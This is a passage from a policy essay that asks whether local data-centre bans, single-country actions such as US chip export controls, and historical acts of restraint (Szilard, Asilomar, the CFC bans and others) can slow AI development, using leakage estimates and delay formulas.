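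Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, has cheaper land and more power, and is close enough to serve Singapore's customers without a noticeable lag. The research firm DC Byte put Johor's data-centre capacity at about 10 megawatts in 2021 and about 1,600 in mid-2024. The second figure includes projects that were under construction, committed or only planned, and much less was running. Princeton Digital Group, a Singapore-based company, planned a 150-megawatt campus in Johor and marketed it, together with a site on the Indonesian island of Batam, as an extension of Singapore.

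Not all of Johor's growth was leakage. The worldwide AI boom began during the same years and Chinese companies wanted computing outside China, so Johor would have attracted some of this demand anyway. But Johor planned enough capacity that it could have replaced everything Singapore gave up, which is the most that could have leaked.

They took several years to do so, though. Suppose that Singapore would otherwise have approved and built another 100 megawatts a year. By the end of 2021, after two years, it would have lost 200 megawatts, and Johor could have replaced at most 10 of them, or 5%, even if leakage to Johor eventually approached 100%. A temporary reduction can still matter if something important would have happened before the neighbours built their own sites. Johor has also begun to turn applicants away, partly because it is short of water and power itself.

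In Dublin, by contrast, existing data centres kept growing despite limits on new ones. Ireland's energy regulator tightened the conditions for connecting data centres in 2021, and the grid operator EirGrid then indicated that it would make no new connections around Dublin until about 2028. But existing sites had contracts for much more power than they were using, so they could keep adding machines. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity use rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Some developers also asked for gas connections to generate their own power. In late 2025 the regulator reopened the grid to new data centres that bring enough generation or storage to cover their own demand.

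In both places, computing kept growing for years because of decisions made before the pause. We can see where at least some of Singapore's blocked projects went, but we mostly can't trace Dublin's, because a company that would have built there could choose any of several European cities, and its share of each city's growth would be hard to notice.

### How this compares with carbon leakage

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When one region makes it expensive to emit carbon, some production may move to places where it is cheaper. The carbon leakage rate is the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the fall in the region with the policy. Branger and Quirion's 2014 review of 25 modelling studies found rates mostly between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%. Studies of actual outcomes often find less leakage. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*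 (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had moved emissions abroad through trade.

Leakage seems to be higher over short distances and inside one company. Bartram, Hou and Kim, in *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (2022), found that after California introduced its carbon market, companies short of money moved emissions to their plants in other states. An American county's position is closer to California's, because it is surrounded by other counties under the same federal laws.

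These studies give good reason to doubt that leakage is always near 100%, but the 14% figure almost certainly doesn't apply to data-centre bans. Europe gave its most exposed factories many free permits, so they had little reason to leave, whereas a county that bans data centres leaves developers no way to build there. Cement is heavy and expensive to ship, while a data centre's output costs almost nothing to transmit. Climate policy also mostly affects existing factories, while a moratorium affects buildings that haven't been started. These differences suggest more leakage for computing, though a new site needs a lot of electricity, which may be hard to find.

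### From lost computing to lost time

Suppose that a rule removes a share s of the world's AI compute, and that a share L of this reappears elsewhere. The world is left with 1 − s(1 − L) of what it would have had. If compute grows G-fold a year, the time needed to get back to the original level, in years, is

−ln(1 − s(1 − L)) / ln G

The table uses a G of 2.5, and also the growth of 3.3 a year that Epoch AI estimates for recent years.

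| Share removed (s) | Leakage (L) | Delay if G = 2.5 | Delay if G = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 4 days | 3 days |
| 5% | 0 | 20 days | 16 days |
| 70% | 80% | 2 months | 1.5 months |
| 70% | 20% | 11 months | 8 months |

No group of towns could bring about the scenario in the last row. That would take something like a halt across the whole United States, which has about the share of the world's compute shown in that row.

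The bans in force are closer to the first two rows. SemiAnalysis's 2.3 gigawatts are about 6% of the 38 gigawatts it expects in 2027. If American data centres make up 70% of the world's AI compute, that is about 4% of the world total. The delay would be about 17 days with no leakage and a little over three days with 80% leakage. These figures are probably too high, since not every data centre is for AI and the three projects are delayed rather than cancelled.

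The formula leaves out algorithmic progress. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so they could reach a given capability before they had replaced the missing ones. If better methods tripled the value of each chip every year, the delay would shrink from 11 months to about five. But researchers need chips to discover those methods, so a large loss of compute would also slow this progress, and the true delay would probably be between five and 11 months.

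It also treats every chip as equally important. When sites become scarce, frontier developers have the money to outbid most others for those that remain. Lawyers already tell the owners of approved data centres that local limits may let them charge higher rents. A university or a small company might therefore lose more computing than Anthropic or Google, which would make the delay at the frontier even shorter.

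### How many bans could add up

How much of the blocked computing moves elsewhere depends on how many other places will still accept data centres. Suppose developers want to build 40 gigawatts, there are suitable sites for 80, and towns then close sites at random.

| Sites closed | Would have been built there | Not built anywhere | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GW | 10 GW | 0 | 100% |
| 40 GW | 20 GW | 0 | 100% |
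| 60 GW | 30 GW | 20 GW | 33% |
| 70 GW | 35 GW | 30 GW | 14% |

The first 40 gigawatts of closures only move data centres elsewhere. After that, each gigawatt that towns close reduces the total that developers can build by a gigawatt. A study of the first hundred bans would correctly find no effect on the total, but that finding couldn't be assumed to hold for the next hundred.

Real sites also differ in quality, so bans could start to hinder developers before they run out of sites. The second choice may be further from a pipeline or have a longer wait for a grid connection. Aton notes that hundreds of local governments, each with its own rules, are harder to lobby than a few statehouses. Bans may also spread partly because of leakage, if people hear that a project rejected in the next county is coming to theirs. Indiana's map is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

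Nobody knows how many good sites are left. American grid queues hold more than a terawatt of requests, but most are speculative, as the Texas sorting showed, so the total is a poor guide to how many sites remain. Morgan Stanley's analysts expect the federal government to keep supporting construction, but think it will be limited by the accumulation of local decisions that federal policy can't control. SemiAnalysis thinks bans would have to be much more widespread and restrictive to delay the buildout. One of its analysts, Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros, said the firm would worry if a state such as Texas imposed a strict moratorium that also covered data centres with their own power.

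Texas may provide the test. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in November's election and takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. If she keeps the promise and the courts allow it, researchers could record the planned opening date of each of the 204 projects in ERCOT's top tier, then find out where its transformers, turbines and chips went. If the equipment were running in Oklahoma or Louisiana by about the same dates, the ban would have moved computing. If it were still in warehouses, and the companies' total capacity had fallen short by about as much as Texas had blocked, the ban would have reduced it.

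## What one country can do alone

A national ban would be harder to get around than one in a Texas county, because a company can't move its staff and data centres abroad as easily as it can pick another county. But most governments could hold back almost none of the world's frontier AI, though a few could hold back most of it.

### What each country has

The three leading developers are American, and their closest foreign competitors are Chinese. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are not near the frontier. Britain could disrupt one of the leaders because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could continue with its American staff and computers. In a chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models.

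The chips are almost as concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share has risen from 60 to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which uses the same research. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were less powerful on average. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026).

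The American government also has power over some computing abroad, because American companies own it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, some of it in other countries. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump said he would not let American companies build any data centres abroad. He wants more data centres, but such a rule would also put more of the world's computing in the United States, where a later president could restrict it.

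If a country with 2% of the world's AI compute and no leading developer banned frontier training, the ban would delay the growth of the world's compute by about six days, according to the leakage formula for local bans. The delay would be shorter if its developers rented chips elsewhere.

### The chokepoints

A country with no frontier developer may still have a chokepoint, meaning a supplier that AI development needs and cannot soon replace. A leading AI chip passes through several:

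1. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chip. Its chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Google and Amazon design much of the rest.
2. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. No other company sells them.
3. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture almost every leading AI chip.
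4. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States, make high-bandwidth memory. This consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly. By the end of 2025 it made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*.
5. TSMC joins the processor and the memory in one package. Nearly all of this work happens in Taiwan, as 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, notes.

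Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* names processor manufacturing, packaging and memory as the main bottlenecks, and all three have been in short supply since 2023. Nvidia's designs would probably be the easiest to replace, since several other companies already design good AI chips. But those companies, like Nvidia, mostly depend on TSMC.

These countries could all slow AI, but at very different speeds:

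| Country that stops | What others lose | When they would notice |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The three leading developers and most of the chips in use | At once |
| Taiwan | Almost all new leading AI chips | Within months |
| South Korea | Most new high-bandwidth memory | Within months |
| Netherlands | New machines for making advanced chips | After years |
| A country with neither leading developers nor a chokepoint | A few per cent of compute at most | Perhaps never |

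If Taiwan stopped exporting AI chips, installed chips would keep running, but developers would run short of new ones very quickly. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate about 70% of the chips running a year from now have yet to be installed. A Dutch ban on selling new chipmaking machines would take longer to have an effect, because TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it has, as long as it could get parts and repairs.

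None of these smaller countries is likely to do this for the sake of slowing AI. The United States could retaliate against either Taiwan, which depends on American weapons, or the Netherlands, whose company ASML gets the light sources for its machines from a subsidiary in San Diego. China has a chokepoint too, with about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy originate there, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). One country's power over the supply chain therefore depends partly on whether the others let it use that power.

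The Dutch government has used its chokepoint against China. Since 2019, under American pressure, it has not let ASML sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines there. Epoch AI expects that China won't have its own machines until after 2030. A single licensing decision has held back the chip industry of a much larger country for seven years, though the Dutch probably wouldn't have made it without that pressure.

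### If the United States paused alone

In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that opponents of American AI laws often say that if the United States slows down, "China will just jump ahead and beat us." He called the argument "absolutely correct". He wanted chip controls to widen the lead, so that a country two years ahead could spend six months on safety and still be ahead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought the lead was only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

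80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks and disputes his reasoning. China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, but their makers rely on American chips and American models to stay that close. One method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the American lead would be about 13 months without distillation (cited in Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). The Chinese government rejects American accusations of aggressive distillation.

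The newsletter post *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American models, slowing the development of those models might slow progress worldwide without a treaty. The post describes this as speculation, though, and notes that Chinese laboratories have also invented techniques that American ones now use.

We can see what the two sides disagree about by imagining that Chinese developers keep up only by learning from American models, and that they have less to learn as the gap closes. Let g be the gap in months, which starts at 6.5, and let a be the pace they could manage with nothing left to copy, as a share of the current American pace. Their pace is then

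a + (1 − a) × g/6.5

At first, developers elsewhere move as fast as the Americans did. Once they reach the level where the Americans stopped, they move at rate *a*. The table shows how long they take to reach that level, and how long to reach the level American developers would have reached a year later if they had continued.

| Chinese pace with nothing to copy (a) | Time to the level where the US stopped | Time to the level a year further on | Counterfactual delay |
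|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5 months | 18.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 80% | 7.3 months | 22.3 months | 10.3 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 33 months | 21 months |
| 25% | 12 months | 60 months | 48 months |

China catches up within a year in every row, so the people who expect this are probably right. But even after China passed the United States, the frontier would still be years behind schedule if *a* were 50% or less. The American government might find this unacceptable for military reasons even if it made the world safer.

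We can't infer from the 13-month estimate how fast Chinese developers could advance by themselves. If they would settle 13 months behind without distillation, losing access to American models' outputs would set them back 6.5 months once, and they would then advance at the American pace. They might keep that pace by using published methods, or they might be capable of it by themselves.

An American pause could also speed up Chinese AI development. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but if American models stopped improving, customers and investors might move to Chinese ones, and some foreign researchers might leave the United States. Chips matter even more. If American companies stopped buying them and the government allowed exports, Nvidia would have a strong incentive to sell them to China. If American companies kept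 buying chips during the pause, they could later make up some of the lost time.

American companies sometimes keep a finished model to themselves for months, and these delays offer a way to test how far Chinese developers depend on American ones. If Chinese developers learn mainly from public models, the time they take to match an American model should be fairly constant when measured from its release. If they make most of their progress independently, that time should be steadier when measured from the date the model was finished. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at hacking four months after Mythos's general release, but one case can't show which interval is steadier.

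A slowdown in public releases would also leave American companies free to develop stronger models in private. *America First* presents this as an advantage because it would preserve the American lead. However, such a slowdown would do little to reduce the risk of an accident inside one of those companies.

### What American chip controls have done

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the largest test so far of what one country can do to AI development, although they restrain a rival rather than the United States itself. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that their real target is advanced AI, and that chips matter because training such systems takes so much computing.

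Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite the controls, smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. Epoch based the figure on two estimates. The first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, adjusted for undetected cases, and came to 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the amount each was likely to sell, and came to 700,000. The combined figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

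American prosecutors say smugglers in one case used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers while the real ones went to China, according to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. Chinese companies can also rent American chips abroad without smuggling. The Institute for Progress estimates that this would give them access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian site ServerNews.

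Chinese chipmakers have been much slower to provide substitutes. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, but that Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much computing power. The main problem is memory. Huawei has been using up foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and with only Chinese memory its computing output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China produced for it that year, Epoch thinks it would reach only about 11%. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production and still projects that its computing output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

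Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that are trying to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. U.S. export controls have given these companies customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But China has also restricted imports of Nvidia's H20, a chip the United States was willing to sell, so it probably would have supported its own chipmakers even without the controls.

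The controls have almost certainly left China with less compute than it would have bought. Chinese customers spent nearly $18 billion on H20s before the United States restricted that chip too in 2025, which suggests they would have spent a lot more on better ones. It is harder to show that the controls have held back Chinese models. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, and the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much for training. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, those gaps put China 20 and 28 months behind in compute, but its best models are only about six and a half months behind.

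Distillation, efficient engineering and the chips that got past the controls probably explain part of the difference. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, which doesn't directly improve the next model. And we don't know how far behind China would be without the controls. It might be level, or still a few months behind because its companies have less money, so we can't treat the six and a half months as the delay that the controls caused.

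### Where the controls stand now

American policy has moved in both directions in 2026. In January the government began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 was then far from Nvidia's best chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that exporters have to show that the computing power they send won't exceed half of what they ship to American customers.

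On 31 May the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any foreign country also need licences for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that some subsidiaries may have been buying Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips without licences through places such as Malaysia.

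A stricter rule followed on 16 November. Exporters now need licences to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and data centres abroad have to check their customers more carefully. The rule also limits sales to data centres that plan to rent the chips to Chinese companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. A Chinese executive has reasons to complain about any restriction, but Lau doesn't sound as if he has a substitute ready.

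The next day Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping even the licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). The company gave no reason. Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of these sales, had lost his job as chief executive the week before.

The stricter policy may not last. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but he also warned that China would then "make them themselves". He told Fox News that Blackwell chips might be acceptable in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China has threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to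 the United States was due to end in late November. The controls depend on what the American government will give up to keep them and on what China can build.

### Italy bans ChatGPT for a month

Most countries don't control any chips and can restrict only what happens inside their borders. Italy tried this in 2023, when its data-protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for Italian users at the end of March.

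David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the hourly output of programmers in Italy and other European countries, using more than 8,000 accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used more than 36,000 accounts and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse at routine tasks.

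So the ban may have disrupted Italian programmers for a few days, until many of them found a way around it. The first study measured the use of ChatGPT, whose models OpenAI had already trained. It doesn't show that a country can't restrain AI alone, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. A government that can't keep its citizens off a website could still easily stop a company from running 100,000 chips in a building that officials can inspect.

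Italy got OpenAI to make some changes to ChatGPT. When OpenAI restored access there after about four weeks, it had added privacy notices, an age check and a form that let people across Europe, not only in Italy, object to the use of their data for training.

### Rules that reach beyond the border

A government can influence foreign companies by setting conditions for selling to its citizens. Anu Bradford, a law professor, describes in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) how companies often follow European rules worldwide because making a separate product for Europe would cost more.

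The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. If training used more than 10^25 computing operations, the company normally has to notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

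Training looks like a good target for this kind of rule, because no company wants to train a second frontier model just for Europe. But a company can easily release the same model at different times in different places. Suppose Europe provides 20% of a company's sales and requires three months of tests before release. The company could wait three months everywhere, or it could sell the model elsewhere at once and lose only three months of European sales, a fifth as much. Companies have already delayed or withheld products in Europe without delaying the technology itself. Google brought its chatbot Bard to the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its British and American release, and in 2024 Meta withheld from Europe new Llama models that could process images.

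California has additional leverage over AI companies because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered there. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, equal to about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure.

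A state can have a larger effect by letting people sue, as Illinois does under its 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act. The act requires companies to get consent before they collect a person's faceprint. In 2022, the facial-recognition company Clearview AI settled a lawsuit under the act by agreeing to stop selling its faceprint database to most private companies in the United States. One state's law thus restricted an AI product nationwide, though that product had little to do with frontier training.

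No frontier developer is publicly known to have cancelled, shrunk or postponed a training run because of the European, Californian or Illinois laws. The laws may still have affected safeguards, since companies now have to write down tests and precautions that they could once have skipped. The European Act also makes developers respect requests from European copyright holders to keep their work out of training data, even when they train elsewhere. That could change what goes into a model sold worldwide, but outsiders can't see how much material companies have left out. A law would be more likely to delay training if developers had to meet its conditions before starting a run and couldn't avoid them by leaving the market.

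For now, the American rule of 16 November is the best available test of what one country can do. Before the rule could have had any effect, the Institute for Progress forecast that rented foreign chips would provide almost a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If the rule removes most of that compute and Chinese models fall a year behind American ones, one government will have slowed another country's developers. If China loses the chips but its models stay about six months behind, compute did not determine how fast they improved. To find out whether copying did, researchers would need to know when American companies finished their models as well as when they released them. If the Chinese lag grows whenever American companies delay releasing finished models, a pause by the United States alone could slow all frontier AI development.

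## What single acts of restraint achieved in earlier technologies

No one will know for years what the restraint of 2026 achieved. Earlier attempts to hold back a technology are easier to judge, because historians can now read what the rivals were thinking at the time. Six well-documented attempts, by actors ranging from one physicist to the American government, had very different results.

### Szilard and the secret of fission

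Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. When he heard in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what followed from the physicists' letters and telegrams. A bomb was possible only if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. Only two groups were measuring this, one around Szilard and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in New York and the other led by Frédéric Joliot in Paris.

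Fermi disliked secrecy, but in March he agreed to hold back Columbia's results. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington also offered to cooperate. Joliot refused. The pact was unprecedented and seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to it. They also feared that rivals would take the credit and the funding, and a mistaken American news report had convinced them that the secret was already out.

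Szilard hadn't made his request very clearly. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled writing to Joliot in February that there should be no publication if uranium did release neutrons. But as Weart summarizes the letter, it said only that perhaps steps should be taken and that a cable might follow, and no cable came for eight weeks.

The French refusal alone defeated the plan to keep fission research secret. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and warned their governments, which began supporting nuclear research.

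Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactors, and Columbia persuaded a furious Fermi not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The finding meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. In June, as France was collapsing, the physicist Gregory Breit got journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks, American physicists had stopped publishing anything sensitive.

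They hadn't stopped the research, though. Szilard wanted to slow down only Germany. In October 1939 he attended the first meeting of the U.S. government's Uranium Committee, which recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*.

Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's carbon result might have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany then relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. If Bothe had seen Fermi's figure, he might have suspected a problem with his sample.

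Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that the sample really was unsuitable. They recalculated the wartime measurements in millibarns, a unit for how readily atoms capture neutrons. Bothe's graphite came to 7.7, compared with 4.1 for the graphite National Carbon made for Fermi's first reactor and about 3.2 for pure carbon. Boron was the main cause. The Americans had found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and used the highest wartime priority to take over National Carbon's production. Germany had stopped receiving American coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for making steel.

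Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron by April 1941 without Fermi's figure. The German army knew about it when it rejected graphite the following February, having judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Fermi's result could have given the Germans this clue a year earlier, but it would not have given them the coke they needed to make purer carbon. Keeping the result secret therefore probably mattered less in Germany than Weart suggests. The secrecy may have done more to mislead Britain, an ally, because Joliot's colleagues had fled there and the British adopted their view that carbon was unpromising.

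When scientists stopped publishing, they could also alert other countries to secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

### Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, helped build the atomic bomb because he feared Germany would get one first. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

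Rotblat's colleagues kept working on the bomb after he left. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that their most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral objection. The Americans tested a bomb less than seven months after he left, and nothing suggests that his departure delayed it.

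Rotblat had no chance to set an example either. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos told him not to discuss his reasons, so he agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues couldn't learn that he had resigned in protest. By contrast, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, more than 100 million people saw his message.

Rotblat's later influence was much greater. He helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts affected Soviet policy, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the governments' own reasons for wanting agreements. Rotblat's motives for leaving are also in some doubt. The main evidence is an account he wrote 40 years later, and Martin Underwood has pointed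 out discrepancies between it and Rotblat's papers.

### Biologists pause recombinant DNA research

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists asked biologists everywhere to defer certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting DNA from tumour-causing viruses. Berg had already postponed one such experiment himself.

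As far as anyone knows, biologists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. The next year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the researchers it funded, and other countries adopted similar ones.

The moratorium lasted only about seven months, but the NIH rules affected some experiments for longer. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its work to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in Britain. Its competitors at the new company Genentech had an advantage because they used synthetic genes, which the rules didn't cover, and they succeeded first. The NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents failed to occur.

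Homeland Security Newswire credits Asilomar with keeping research from getting ahead of scientists' understanding of the risks. But the historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the scientists kept control of their own field by limiting the discussion to laboratory accidents and leaving out biological warfare and wider ethical questions. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the whole alarm was a mistake. If he was right, the pause is good evidence that scientists can halt research together, but not that halting it made anyone safer.

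### The United States gives up biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. He ordered the destruction of the American stockpile and limited research to defence. He gave up little by doing this, because his advisers thought the weapons added almost nothing to the country's nuclear arsenal and might one day give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale.

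Britain had already abandoned its own biological weapons programme and proposed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union at first insisted that the treaty ban chemical weapons as well, but dropped this condition in 1971. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and nearly every country has now joined.

The Soviet Union signed the convention too, then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on Soviet biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that the programme had existed. The convention provided for no inspections, so for two decades other countries could do little more than suspect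 a violation.

American restraint helped to produce a nearly universal rule, but the Soviet Union, America's main rival, used the opportunity to get ahead. Historians disagree about why. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat, argued in 2000 that American double agents had fed the Soviets false reports of a continuing secret programme in the United States. If so, the Soviets may have believed that the Americans were breaking the rule too. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe how Soviet biologists interested the military in genetic engineering, partly to get money for their neglected field. The biologists would have had that motive even if Nixon had done nothing.

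### The ban on CFC sprays

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs were then the usual propellant in spray cans. Johnson Wax, an American maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using them. The US government banned them from most sprays in 1978, after many consumers had already switched to other products.

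Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar bans. The European Community asked only for a 30% cut in aerosol use and capped its producers' capacity at a level above their output. Reported world production of the two main CFCs fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982. But manufacturers sold more CFCs for refrigerators, foam and other uses, and by 1987 production was almost back to its peak. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, since nobody had much reason to pay more for them.

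International talks then stalled because each side proposed a rule it already met. The Americans and their allies wanted every country to ban CFC sprays, while the Europeans wanted a cap on production capacity. In 1986 American producers endorsed international limits, partly because they feared that their government would restrict them alone again. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. At first it required countries to halve their production and use of CFCs, and later amendments ended nearly all of it.

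Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, emphasizes diplomacy and American leadership in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more credit to expert assessments of the science and of the available substitutes. Other writers stress DuPont's hope of profiting from those substitutes. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 complicates all these explanations, because it might have led to a treaty even if no country had banned CFC spray cans. But the American ban gave a powerful industry a reason to want the same rules for its foreign competitors. This is probably the best evidence in the six cases that acting alone can make a joint limit more likely.

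### The limits on stem-cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue, but scientists usually destroy an embryo to obtain them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. Private donors and states could still pay for work on new lines. The policy also provided the first federal money for research on these cells, including about $24 million in 2005.

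Britain, Israel, Singapore and several other countries were more permissive. To measure how American scientists fared, *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) took 16 important papers published before the policy and counted how often American and foreign researchers cited them afterwards. It used papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, for comparison, because this was another American breakthrough from 1998 but the policy didn't affect it.

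American output was 35–40% lower than this comparison predicted. The shortfall was about 60% in 2003, shrank to between a quarter and a third over the next few years, and was no longer statistically significant by 2007. Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere did not. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept this work physically separate from federally funded research. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell significantly below the expected level only in 2001.

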